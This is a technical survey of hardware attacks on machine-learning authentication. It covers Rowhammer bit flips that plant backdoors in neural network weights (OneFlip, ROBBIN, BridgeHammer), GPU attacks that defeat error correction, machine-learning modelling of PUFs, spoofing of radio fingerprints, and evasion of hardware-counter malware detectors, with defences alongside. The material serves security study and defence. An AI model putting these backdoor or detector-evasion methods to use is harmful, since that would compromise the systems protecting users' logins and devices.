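A Rowhammer bit flip changes only the copy of the model in memory. The operating system does not register a write, so it never saves the change to disk. The signature on the model file still verifies, and a laboratory that reloads the file finds a clean model. Reloading the model also removes the backdoor until the attacker repeats the attack. Backdoors triggered by processor arithmetic, by contrast, are in the file from the start.

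### What one bit does to a weight

Models often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number and multiply it by a common scale Δ:

weight = (−128 b₇ + 64 b₆ + 32 b₅ + … + 2 b₁ + b₀) × Δ

The top bit, b₇, counts as −128, which lets the format represent negative numbers. The effect of a flip therefore depends on which bit flips. The table shows this for a stored value of 3 and a scale of 0.01.

| Bit flipped | Stored bits | Whole number | Weight |
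|---|---|---|---|
| None | 00000011 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Lowest | 00000010 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Second highest | 01000011 | 67 | 0.67 |
| Highest | 10000011 | 3 − 128 = −125 | −1.25 |

The range is far wider for 32-bit floating-point weights. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight of 0.75, which one flip can turn into 0.875, 1.5, −0.75 or about 2.5 × 10³⁸, depending on the bit.

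Such a jump can easily ruin a model. *Terminal Brain Damage* examined 19 image classifiers and found that most had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed over 90% of the model's accuracy. A backdoor is harder to plant, because the model has to keep working normally until it receives the trigger.

### From 84 flips to one

Two early attack designs, TBT (2020) and ProFlip (2021), needed 84 and 12 bit flips respectively to plant a backdoor in ResNet-20, a small image classifier. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Both designs assumed that an attacker could flip any bit, but according to Roy and colleagues, only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable.

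The operating system divides memory into 4 KB pages, so 8 GB holds about 2.1 million of them. If vulnerable cells are spread at random, about one page in 2,000 has one at the position of a chosen bit, which gives around 1,050 suitable pages. Only one page in 4 million has vulnerable cells at two chosen positions, so the expected number of suitable pages in the whole memory drops to about 0.5, and finding a page that matches three chosen bits is practically impossible.

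In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) therefore allowed only one bit flip per page. They were the first to carry out the whole attack on real hardware. Their trigger worked 94% of the time on ResNet-20, and the model still classified over 91% of ordinary pictures correctly.

OneFlip, the attack by Li and colleagues, reduced the number of bit flips needed to one in the whole model. It targets the final layer, which multiplies the outputs of the previous layer's neurons by weights and adds the results to get a score for each category. The attacker picks a weight that one flip raises above 1, for example from 0.75 to 1.5, while most other weights stay below 1. The attacker then calculates a faint pattern that raises the output of the neuron feeding that weight, say from 0.1 to 10. The neuron's contribution to the chosen category's score rises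 from 0.075 to 15, which is usually enough to give that category the highest score.

Across four image datasets, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.06 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the pattern alone worked 14% of the time and the flip alone 10%, which is chance for ten categories. The team reproduced the necessary memory faults on DDR3 and DDR4. OneFlip works on 32-bit weights. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, also from 2025, presented a version for models with rounded weights.

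### Designing the backdoor around the chip

Hammering memory to flip one bit usually flips others nearby. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip on a ResNet-20 model using three DDR4 memory modules. On the most vulnerable module, the unwanted flips reduced the trigger's success to 66.7% and the model's accuracy to 64.2%. This result comes from a competing team and depends on its hammering method, but it shows that the number of intended flips does not reliably predict what happens in the chip.

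ROBBIN, which the team published in August 2026, makes the unwanted flips part of the design. The attacker first maps which cells flip on the target machine and in which direction. The pattern differs even between chips of the same model, enough to serve as a device fingerprint. For each page *p* of the model and each vulnerable memory page *d*, the attacker's program calculates a score. For 8-bit weights, leaving aside the top bit, it is

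r(p, d) = Σ |g| × 2ᵇ

The sum covers every bit of *p* that would flip on *d*. *b* is the bit's position within its weight, and *g* measures how strongly that weight affects the trigger. The program then tests the 20 most promising memory pages for each model page. It keeps the memory page that most improves the trigger's success without lowering ordinary accuracy below a chosen limit.

ROBBIN achieved close to 90% attack success on memory modules from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The tests used two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and the larger VGG-16. Accuracy stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 93% for the clean models. In another test, on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 model followed the trigger 97.7% of the time and lost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy.

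Part of this success came from ROBBIN's trigger, a patch that covers about a tenth of the picture. On one module, the patch alone misled the clean ResNet-20 62% of the time with 8-bit weights and 49% of the time with 32-bit weights. The flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, November 2026) extended the method to graphics units built into the main processor. It used an Intel desktop chip whose graphics unit shares memory with the ordinary processor cores. The cores load the model and the graphics unit reads the same copy, so faults caused from the cores also affect the graphics unit's calculations.

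The attacker must intervene twice. After the model has been compiled for the graphics unit, the attacker pauses the victim process, forces the relevant pages out of memory and makes the system reload them onto vulnerable memory pages. Once the graphics unit is connected to the weights, the attacker pauses the process again and hammers the memory. To find the right moments, the attacker repeatedly removes a shared instruction from the processor's cache and times the reload. A fast reload means the victim has just used the instruction.

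| Model and weight size | Bits flipped | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 70 | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | 319 | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 1,513 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 359 | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 496 | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 1,701 | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

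Across the six configurations, all using CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 88.9% of the time on average, and accuracy fell from about 92% to an average of 86.3%.

### What the attacker must know and control

OneFlip, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer require the attacker to have an exact copy of the model's weights, and further training makes that copy out of date. On CIFAR-10, further training reduced OneFlip's average success rate to about 13%, although the best combination of bit and trigger still worked almost every time. Further training also weakened the compiler backdoors.

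*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack for which the attacker needs to know only the model's structure. Models with 8-bit weights usually keep a few numbers at higher precision, such as the constants that each layer adds to its results. Flipping almost any bit in these numbers does serious damage. On a real computer, the attack brought the median accuracy of ten models to within 2.2 percentage points of random guessing, but it does not plant a backdoor.

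The attacker also needs to run a program on the same machine and have time to map its memory. BridgeHammer assumes that the attacker can pause the victim process, which is a particularly strong assumption. On Linux, an ordinary program can normally pause only processes that belong to the same user. A program with that user's rights may have easier ways to interfere, such as replacing the model file.

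| Requirement | Personal phone | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | Feasible for a model inside an app, harder for the built-in matcher | Feasible if the company uses a public model unchanged |
| Program on the same machine | A malicious app | A rented program or virtual machine that lands on the right server |
| Map of vulnerable cells | A new map for every phone | One map can serve for as long as the memory stays in place |
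| Control over where the model sits in memory | Difficult if the matcher runs in isolated memory | Depends on how the provider separates customers |
| Pausing the model, for BridgeHammer | The system normally prevents it | Normally impossible from another customer's virtual machine |

A thief with a locked phone usually can't install the app this attack needs. A malicious app already on the phone may share memory chips with the isolated matcher, and Arm TrustZone blocks forbidden accesses but not electrical disturbance. The app would still have to get the matcher's pages onto cells whose bits it can flip. Apple's newer Secure Enclaves check their memory for changes, which should catch a flipped bit.

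A shared server is a better target, because one corrupted model may serve thousands of accounts. Roy and colleagues consider long-running cloud services the most relevant case, but Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low because many companies keep their models confidential and an attacker may struggle to get onto the right machine.

### From a picture category to a match score

As an example of what OneFlip might do, SecurityWeek describes a face recognition system that mistakes anyone wearing certain glasses for the company's chief executive. The researchers did not test this. George Mason University (2025), where the attack was developed, reported that they were looking only at images because image classifiers are so popular. The ROBBIN and BridgeHammer papers don't test face verification either.

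The method would not transfer directly. The last layer of a face network produces an embedding, so a trigger that raises one output changes only one of perhaps 512 numbers. If it raises number *i* far above all the others, the cosine similarity to the victim's template *t* approaches

tᵢ / ‖t‖

For a number of typical size, this is 1/√512, or about 0.044. Rahimi and colleagues' threshold for ArcFace was 0.364. An attacker who could raise *k* numbers of typical size in the right proportions would need

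√(k / 512) ≥ 0.364

which means at least 68 of them. If the template's numbers follow a bell curve and the attacker picks the largest, about ten are enough. The attacker would therefore need several flips, chosen to suit one victim's face. As with the compiler backdoors, a PAD model is probably the easier target.

In *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, Dumford and Scheirer (2018) backdoored a ResNet-50 face matcher by editing its weights directly. The matcher compared faces by cosine similarity against a threshold. They repeatedly altered a random 1% of the weights in its first layer, about 94 at a time, and kept the changes that helped the attack. The attack succeeded for 15% of 150 pairs of impostor and victim. It counted as a success if the matcher accepted at least 40% of the impostor's pictures as the victim and its accuracy on everyone else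 changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, instead changed the last layer so that the network confused two chosen people. Their edited network declared pictures of the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson to be the same person 98.47% of the time, with almost no effect on others. One way to merge two people is to remove the direction in which their embeddings differ. If *u* is a list of length 1 pointing in that direction, the new embedding is

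f′(x) = f(x) − (u · f(x)) u

If the two original embeddings have equal length and are perpendicular, the impostor's new embedding has a similarity of 0.71 to the victim's old template, well above ArcFace's threshold. The impostor needs no patch or mask, and so would present a real, live face to a liveness check.

This edit changes most of the hundreds of thousands of weights in a matrix. BridgeHammer's largest attack flipped 1,701 bits, and it was limited to bits that could be flipped on that chip. The two face studies show that changing weights can backdoor a matcher, but not that Rowhammer can make those changes.

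For a login, the threshold may be an easier target than the model. If the program stores a threshold of 0.364 as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.364, and the matcher accepts nearly everyone. The attacker would still have to find the number in memory and get its sign bit into a cell they can flip.

Even a fault that only wrecks a classifier could open some logins. Suppose it adds the same very large list of numbers *c* to every embedding. A phone would probably reject its owner, because the stored template doesn't contain *c*. But a service that runs both a new selfie and an identity photo through the damaged network calculates

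s(f(x) + c, f(y) + c)

which approaches 1 as *c* grows, whoever is in the pictures. A simple safeguard is to test the running model regularly with pictures of two different people and shut it down if they match.

### Graphics memory and error correction

Separate graphics cards have their own memory, which Rowhammer attacks reached only recently. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) hammered four memory banks on an Nvidia A6000 for 30 hours each and found eight bit flips, which were enough to damage the accuracy of machine-learning models. It found none on an A100 or a laptop's RTX 3080.

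Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare this with later attacks.

| Attack | Graphics card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

Graphics cards save time by merging repeated requests for the same row, which weakened earlier attacks. GPUThor spreads its requests across different groups of threads so the card doesn't merge them. It also exploits gaps in the memory's protection, which acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals. Together, these changes let it open the important rows up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

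These counts apply with error-correcting code (ECC) switched off. ECC stores extra check bits with each block of data, which take up about 6% of the memory on these cards. It can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a different single-bit error, in which case ECC "corrects" the wrong bit. Nvidia had recommended ECC as the main defence, and it stopped the attacks that came before GPUThor.

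Across four card models, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. With ECC on, their A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each error disabled the card until it was reset. The card took about 10 milliseconds to shut down after detecting an error, and in that time the attacker's program could use the corrupted data to take full control of the computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes this takeover as working on four cards with ECC on. Lin and colleagues demonstrated it only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not offer ECC.

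Full control of a login server is more useful to an attacker than a backdoor in one model. ECC is still useful because it would correct OneFlip's single bit flip. The OneFlip, ROBBIN and BridgeHammer experiments all used desktop processors that do not support ECC. But researchers have defeated ECC on ordinary DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 memory, so it makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

### Checking the weights in memory

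A program can detect changed weights by hashing the copy in memory and comparing the result with a known correct value. Wang and colleagues added such a check to their BridgeHammer setup, just before the model processes its first picture. It took 2.42 ms for 262 KiB of weights, 111 ms for 14.3 MiB and 206 ms for 24.3 MiB. At that speed, checking a large face network of 250 MB would take about two seconds. Newer processors with dedicated hashing instructions are faster.

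A single check at startup misses any later change to the model, and Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can flip a bit between periodic checks. Checking the model at each login would be better, after the matcher accepts a face but before the system releases the key. Flips normally persist until the model is reloaded, so this check would find any corruption that caused the match. For the 24.3 MiB model, it would add about a fifth of a second to each successful login.

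The hash has to cover the program as well as the weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* that compiled models also have vulnerable bits outside their weights. FrameFlip, an attack described by Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, ruins a model's accuracy by flipping one bit in the code that runs it. Defences that examine only the model don't detect this. In a login system, the threshold and the template need the same protection.

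Some defences change the model itself to limit the damage from a bit flip. Abumandour and colleagues tested one that restricts the range of values inside the network, and it did not reduce CoarseHammer's success. Another, Aegis, takes each answer from a randomly chosen point in the network, which raised the median number of flips the attack needed on ResNet-18 from four to six.

The operating system can also avoid placing the model in vulnerable memory pages. When Roy and colleagues did this on one module, ResNet-20's accuracy returned to 91%, and the trigger worked no more often than it did on a clean model. But this requires mapping the memory first, and between 7.1% and 60.9% of the pages on their three modules were vulnerable. Since ROBBIN needed at most 130 pages, the team suggests excluding only the pages with the most repeatable bit flips, though an attacker could then use the remaining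 vulnerable pages.

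## Models that recognise devices or detect attacks from hardware signals

No two memory chips have the same weak cells, so a Rowhammer attacker has to map each chip separately. Transistors, wires and radio parts also vary slightly between units, and a server can use these variations to recognise a device. The device then doesn't need a stored key that a thief could copy. But an attacker who learns to predict or imitate the variations can impersonate the device.

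### Chips that answer challenges

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on manufacturing differences between chips. It turns an input, called a challenge, into an output, called a response. Even the manufacturer cannot build a second chip that gives the same responses.

A "weak" PUF has only one or a few challenges. The most common kind uses ordinary SRAM. According to *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026), each memory cell settles on 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on small mismatches between its transistors. Temperature, voltage and ageing change some of the bits, so the chip has to correct these errors, for example with a fuzzy extractor, before it can derive a key. The responses normally stay inside the chip, so an attacker has none to learn from.

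A "strong" PUF accepts a very large number of challenges and reveals its responses. Before the device is handed out, the server records some challenge-response pairs. It later sends one of the recorded challenges and checks the response. This is secure only if nobody can predict the responses to challenges they haven't seen.

### The arbiter design and its linear model

In an arbiter PUF, two electrical signals race through a chain of stages, often 64. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals keep or swap paths in one stage. A circuit at the end, the arbiter, outputs +1 or −1 depending on which signal arrives first.

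Write +1 for a stage that keeps the paths and −1 for one that swaps them. A swap reverses any lead that a signal has built up, so the effect of stage *i* on the final result depends on the product of its own challenge bit and all later ones:

φᵢ(c) = cᵢ × cᵢ₊₁ × … × c_k

If *w* lists the chip's delay differences, the response is

response = sign(w · φ(c))

For a chip with three stages and w = (5, −2, 1), if no stage swaps the paths, φ is (1, 1, 1), so the sum is 4 and the response is +1. If only the middle stage swaps them, φ is (−1, −1, 1), so the sum is −2 and the response is −1. The complete model adds one constant, so the model of a 64-stage chip has 65 unknown numbers.

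Anyone who knows the challenge can calculate φ, so each observed pair shows which side of a flat boundary φ is on. That boundary is determined by *w*. Many boundaries fit a few pairs, but as the attacker collects more, those that still fit agree on nearly every new challenge, and the attacker can use any of them as a software copy of the chip. Logistic regression, a standard method, can find such a boundary.

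Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, used this approach against several designs. Their extended study (Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*) gives these results for simulated arbiter PUFs, with training on a single core of an ordinary computer:

| Stages | Correct predictions | Pairs needed | Training time |
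|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 95% | 640 | 0.01 seconds |
| 64 | 99% | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 64 | 99.9% | 18,050 | 0.60 seconds |
| 128 | 95% | 1,350 | 0.06 seconds |
| 128 | 99% | 5,570 | 0.51 seconds |
| 128 | 99.9% | 39,200 | 2.10 seconds |

The number of pairs needed for an error rate ε on a chip with *k* stages is roughly

0.5 × (k + 1) / ε

Going from 64 to 128 stages squares the number of possible challenges but only about doubles the number of challenge-response pairs an attacker needs. Training takes several times as long, but still only about two seconds for 99.9% accuracy. The attack performed almost as well on real chips as in simulation.

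### From the laboratory to a commercial tag

Designers tried to prevent this by running several chains side by side and combining their outputs with XOR, which gives −1 if an odd number of them are −1. The boundary is then no longer flat. To reach 99% accuracy on 64-stage chains, Rührmair and colleagues needed 12,000 pairs for four chains, and 200,000 pairs and 31 hours of computing for six.

Becker (2015), in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, described an attack that works despite the extra chains. When a race is nearly a tie, electrical noise can change the winner, so the response varies if the attacker repeats the challenge. These unstable responses reveal which challenges bring a chain close to a tie, which lets the attacker model one chain at a time. The number of pairs needed then grows only in proportion to the number of chains. In simulation, two million pairs were enough for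 32 chains. Adding more chains would hardly help, because the simulated 32-chain device gave the same response only 64% of the time.

Becker also attacked a commercial product, an RFID tag costing a few cents that used a simpler relative of the four-chain design. Reading 1,024 pairs took 172 milliseconds, and training took a few seconds on a laptop. The model predicted 85.8% of response bits correctly, close to the genuine tag's own reliability of 87.5%. In a 256-bit response, the real tag would get about 32 bits wrong and the copy about 36, so a verifier that tolerates the real tag's errors can hardly exclude the copy. The supplier's test software accepted Becker's clone as genuine.

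One remedy is to correct the errors inside the chip and output only a one-way hash of the responses. Rührmair and colleagues say this stops modelling unless the attacker can probe the signals before they are hashed, but the extra circuits make the PUF less attractive for a tag that has to cost a few cents.

### Newer designs in 2025 and 2026

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, describe a cycle in which designers propose PUFs and attackers break them. The Interpose PUF was introduced in 2018 and broken in 2020. A design that mixed several kinds of feedback lasted from 2020 until it was broken in 2024. No published attack had broken the configurable tristate PUF (CT-PUF), which switches between different circuits depending on the challenge.

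To test PUF designs without waiting for an attack, Fei and colleagues simulate more than a million chips, select those that match the responses an attacker has already seen, and check how far these chips agree on new challenges. In a toy arbiter PUF with three stages, an attacker who knows three challenge-response pairs can predict another response a little over 70% of the time. For CT-PUF, knowing a single pair made the responses to other challenges measurably biased, and the team concludes that the design is not secure. The bias shows that the responses are related to one another, but not how many pairs a practical attack would need.

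Many designers still rely on a weaker test, in which they train a few standard models and report that these fail. Acharya, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF*, collected 80,000 challenge-response pairs per configuration from a circuit of resistors and capacitors. Five kinds of model predicted only 50% to 53% of the response bits, which the team calls strong evidence of resistance. But 55% of the bits were ones, so always guessing 1 would have beaten all five models. The models had memorized their training pairs and missed this bias, so their failure is weak evidence that a better attack would fail. The circuit also accepts only 32-bit challenges, so a table of all 4.3 billion responses would fit in about 17 GB.

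The number of pairs matters as much as the choice of model. *InterPUF* (2026) reports about 52% accuracy for logistic regression trained on 8,000 simulated pairs, which is fewer than Rührmair and colleagues needed for four chains. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends reporting how many pairs an attack needs to reach a given accuracy, because accuracy alone can make very different designs look equally strong.

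### Radio fingerprints

A neural network can learn to recognise a radio transmitter by the small errors its hardware introduces into the signal. The oscillator runs slightly fast or slow, the amplifier distorts the signal, and the two components that are combined to form the signal are never perfectly balanced. For example, a Bluetooth transmitter set to 2.402 GHz will be off by about 24 kHz if its oscillator is off by ten parts per million. The receiver can still decode the message despite such errors.

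*On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) warns that the network may learn traces of the surroundings or the receiver instead of the transmitter. A device may then fail the check after the owner moves it to another room or replaces the receiver. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) notes that algorithms for removing the effects of the surroundings may also erase part of the fingerprint.

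Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested small adversarial changes on a system that recognised ten devices using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. With almost no knowledge of the system, they made it misidentify 81.7% of messages. This would mainly lock out legitimate devices, since the changes did not aim at a particular identity. With full knowledge of the model, they could make up to 98.9% of messages appear to come from a chosen device. The researchers added the changes digitally to signals already received and did not transmit them by radio.

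Impersonation over the air is harder because the attacker's transmitter has its own imperfections. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) trained a network to estimate eight imperfections from a captured Bluetooth signal. They generated new messages with the same imperfections, so the attacker could choose the content instead of replaying an old message. They also measured the distortion their own equipment added, including a frequency shift of about 870 Hz, and subtracted it in advance.

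The attacker needed signals from the target device, but no access to the victim's receiver or model. When the attacker's signals were fed directly into a classifier for 12 devices, more than 97% passed as the target device. With 31 devices, about 40% to 50% passed, partly because some of the boards were so similar that the classifier confused them even without an attack. Signals sent over the air did almost as well when they were strong, but worse at seven metres.

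The targets were identical development boards in a laboratory, and the classifier had to assign every signal to one of the known devices. A real login system could instead reject a signal that doesn't resemble any of them closely enough. The attack succeeded least often when the classifier's input was the change in the signal's phase from moment to moment. Of the methods tested, this one was also the best at recognising genuine devices.

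### CPU-Auth

*CPU-Auth* (Swift, 2024), which became public in October 2026, describes a way to recognise a phone or computer from inside its web browser, whereas recognising a radio requires a suitable receiver. The method is intended as an additional check, for example when a bank notices an unusual card payment.

A processor raises its voltage and clock frequency under load and lowers them when it is idle or too hot. A web page cannot read these settings, but it can measure how long a calculation takes. CPU-Auth works as follows:

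1. A program alternates between heavy calculation and pauses, which forces the processor to keep changing its frequency.
2. At the same time, another program repeatedly generates 1,000 random numbers and records how long each round takes, typically around ten milliseconds.
3. The browser sends the list of times to the server.
4. A neural network turns this list and the one from enrolment into embeddings of 128 numbers each, and a small classifier decides whether they came from the same device.

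A web page cannot choose which part of the processor runs a program, so CPU-Auth starts one copy of the heavy calculation for every thread the processor can run. The timing program then always shares a thread with one of the copies.

Visitors to a public website supplied more than 50,000 recordings, but only 225 devices had at least two, the minimum needed to form a matching pair. No device was used for both training and testing. The best network classified about 95% of pairs correctly and another about 92.5%, while a much deeper network managed only 52.5%, little better than guessing. A conventional method of comparing sequences reached 69%.

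These accuracies are less certain than the size of the collection suggests. The test set contained 9,448 pairs, processed in batches of 64, which leaves 40 for the last batch. Every published score for the three networks equals a whole number of pairs out of 40, so the scores probably describe only that batch. If so, 95% means 38 correct answers, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%.

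The best network accepted every matching pair, but 10% of the pairs it accepted came from different devices. With 95% accuracy, this implies a false match rate of about 9%, whereas Android's limit for biometrics is 1 in 50,000. As an additional check, the network would still stop about 91% of impostors, provided they used their own devices without faking the signals.

Swift acknowledges that an attacker who intercepts a list of times can send it again later. A fresh nonce would not help by itself, because the times do not depend on it. The server could request a different pattern of work and pauses at each login, but an attacker with enough recordings might learn to predict the results, as with an arbiter PUF. Swift also leaves open whether the method can distinguish two phones of the same model, and how the fingerprint changes with time, temperature, humidity, other programs and the choice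 of browser. For example, a phone in a hot car might fail the check even if its owner is using it.

The project began as a proposal for secretly tracking website visitors. A good credential and a good tracker must both be distinctive, stable and hard to change. Users can't delete their processor's behaviour as they can a cookie, and a page can measure it without asking permission. At a false match rate of 9%, about 90,000 of a million other devices would match a given visitor, so CPU-Auth alone would track people poorly. It could still narrow down the possible devices when combined with other details that browsers reveal. Radio fingerprints pose a similar risk, because they could identify a phone even if it regularly changes its Bluetooth address to avoid tracking.

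### Detectors that watch hardware counters

Processors have hardware performance counters that record events such as executed instructions, wrongly predicted branches and failed attempts to find data in the cache (cache misses). Programmers use these counters to find slow code, but a classifier can also use them to look for malware. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) explains that this relies on the assumption that malware of one family behaves similarly, and so leaves similar counts, even when attackers rewrite its code. The counters can also reveal some side-channel and Rowhammer attacks, because these repeatedly force data out of the cache and cause unusually many cache misses. On a login server, such a detector could raise an alarm while another program attacks the matcher.

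Hardware performance counts describe an attack only indirectly, so attackers can evade detectors that rely on them. An attacker can train a substitute model on the detector's outputs, then add harmless operations to the malware until the counts look normal. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* reports that this slows the malware only slightly once its author has reverse-engineered the detector. An attack may also avoid the events that a detector monitors, and GATEBLEED evades such detectors.

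One defence switches between several detectors at random. If malware can fool only one of three detectors, and the system picks one at random for each of ten measurements, the malware escapes all ten checks about once in 59,000 runs. Switching helps less if the same malware can fool more than one detector.

An attacker could also damage the detector itself, for example by briefly disturbing the chip's supply voltage. Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Blindness*, simulated such faults in 140 detectors, using recorded counts from 7,400 program samples. Two of the detectors, each using four counters, show how much the design matters:

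| | Decision tree | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Possible single faults | 3,910 | 25 |
| Faults that cut malware detection by at least five percentage points | 3.9% | 28% |
| Faults with no measurable effect on error rates | 51.5% | None |
| Malware detected after the worst fault | 36.9% | 0% |

Without a fault, the tree detected 97.0% of the malware samples. Most of a tree's many comparisons affect few programs, whereas almost any fault damages a linear classifier, because it relies on a handful of weights. Rowhammer cannot affect a tree built directly as a circuit, because such a tree has no weights in memory.

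Protecting 16 of the tree's 115 parts would reduce the largest loss from 60.1 to 3.3 percentage points, if the protection always worked. Combining ten classifiers with equal votes worked even better. The researchers found no single fault that caused a serious loss for any of the 13 types of classifier compared at four counters. But ten classifiers take up more of the chip, and the researchers did not inject faults into physical hardware.

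A damaged detector that misses most malware raises fewer alarms, which an operator could mistake for a quiet period. Regularly testing it on recorded counts from known malware would reveal a drop in detection as large as the tree's worst case, since it would suddenly miss most samples it used to catch.

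## How weaknesses in separate layers combine, and what certification tests

Researchers have found weaknesses in every layer of a face login, from the camera to the memory chips. Adding another layer makes the login safer if an attacker must defeat it as well as the others, but less safe if the attacker can defeat it instead.

### Two formulas and why neither fits

Suppose a system has *n* independent parts, and an attacker can break part *i* with probability pᵢ. If breaking any one part is enough, the attacker's chance is

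1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Five parts at 2% each give about 9.6%, so every added part makes the system weaker. If the attacker must break all of them, the chances multiply:

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The same five parts then give about 3 in a billion.

A phone can unlock with either a face or a PIN, or it can require both. Suppose a copy of the owner's face succeeds 7% of the time, the most Android allows for its strongest class of biometric, and a thief gets five guesses at a random four-digit PIN, a 0.05% chance. If either one opens the phone, the thief's chance is about 7.05%. If the phone requires both, the chance falls to 0.0035%, but the owner is also locked out whenever either check fails.

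The parts of a real system don't fail independently. An infrared video good enough to pass the matcher is more likely than a poor one to pass the liveness check. If two checks each accept 10% of fakes and their errors are independent, together they accept 1%. But if the second accepts half of the fakes that pass the first, together they accept 5%.

Some checks also guard others. A message authentication code on the camera's data keeps injected pictures away from the matcher, so the matcher's risk rises if the code fails. And one privilege can defeat several parts at once. Let *c* be the chance that an attacker gains control of the operating system and can then bypass all five parts. The chance of breaking them all becomes

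c + (1 − c) × p₁p₂p₃p₄p₅

With *c* at 1%, the result is about 1%, roughly three million times the figure for independent parts.

One way to assess a component is to ask whether its complete failure would help an attacker more than leaving it out would. If a liveness check fails completely, the login is only as weak as one without the check. If an accelerator's driver fails, the attacker may gain control of the kernel, which would not have happened on a computer without that accelerator. Adding layers therefore gives attackers more ways in when those layers are drivers, alternative logins or update mechanisms, but mostly not when they are pure checks.

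### An attack graph for a face login

An attack graph shows what an attacker can obtain and the steps that lead from one gain to the next. To reach the goal, the attacker needs only one path on which every step works. In this example, the goal is a login signature made with the victim's key on a Windows laptop with face login.

| Starting position | Path to the signature | Added component | Effect on the path |
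|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the sensor | Show a copy, pass the liveness check, match the template | Infrared camera | Moves it: a colour screen fails, but Red Bleed's infrared screen worked |
| On the connection | Plug in a forged camera and send false images | Camera that authenticates its data | Removes it, if the protection covers every function and the key stays secret |
| Ordinary program | Wait until the user logs in, then ask the key to sign | TPM | Moves it: the program cannot copy the key but can still use it |
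| Administrator | Plant a template, as in Faceplant, and show the matching face | ESS | Removes it, unless the isolated software has a flaw |
| Another program on the same machine | Flip bits in the model or threshold, then show a face | Error correction and a check before key release | Narrows it; BridgeHammer attacked only image classifiers |
| Holder of the device | Restore old TPM data and keep guessing the PIN | Counter that only goes up | Removes it, if the processor checks the counter and the chip protects its signing key |
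| Supplier | Deliver a matcher or PAD model with a backdoor | Signature on the model file | Leaves it open if the developer signs the bad model |

An attacker can also combine these paths by exploiting a driver flaw to become an administrator and then planting a biometric template. On some graphics cards, a memory fault could provide the first step, since GPUThor led to full control of the computer. Nobody has published a demonstration of the full attack, through to a biometric login, but each step is possible on its own. ESS would stop the attack at the template step.

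An example with invented numbers shows how much such a cut helps, and why the largest remaining path matters more than the number of layers. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of succeeding at the camera, 2% through a planted template and 0.5% through the PIN. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 3.5%. If ESS reduces the second path to 0.1%, which allows for bugs in ESS itself, the total falls to 1.6%. Perfecting ESS would then lower the total by only another 0.1 percentage points, while a camera that halved the first risk would lower it by about 0.5.

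### For and against more hardware

The strongest argument for the hardware is that it helps protect against remote attackers. Anyone on the internet can try a stolen or guessed password, but even a perfect mask of the owner is useless without the device that holds the key. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for US government services, accept biometrics only with such a physical authenticator. They also require a key strength of at least 112 bits, which makes the key impractical to guess.

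The server needs only the public keys, so a thief who copies its database still cannot log in. An attacker has to break into devices one by one. NIST similarly recommends comparing biometrics on the user's device because attacks on a central matcher can affect more people.

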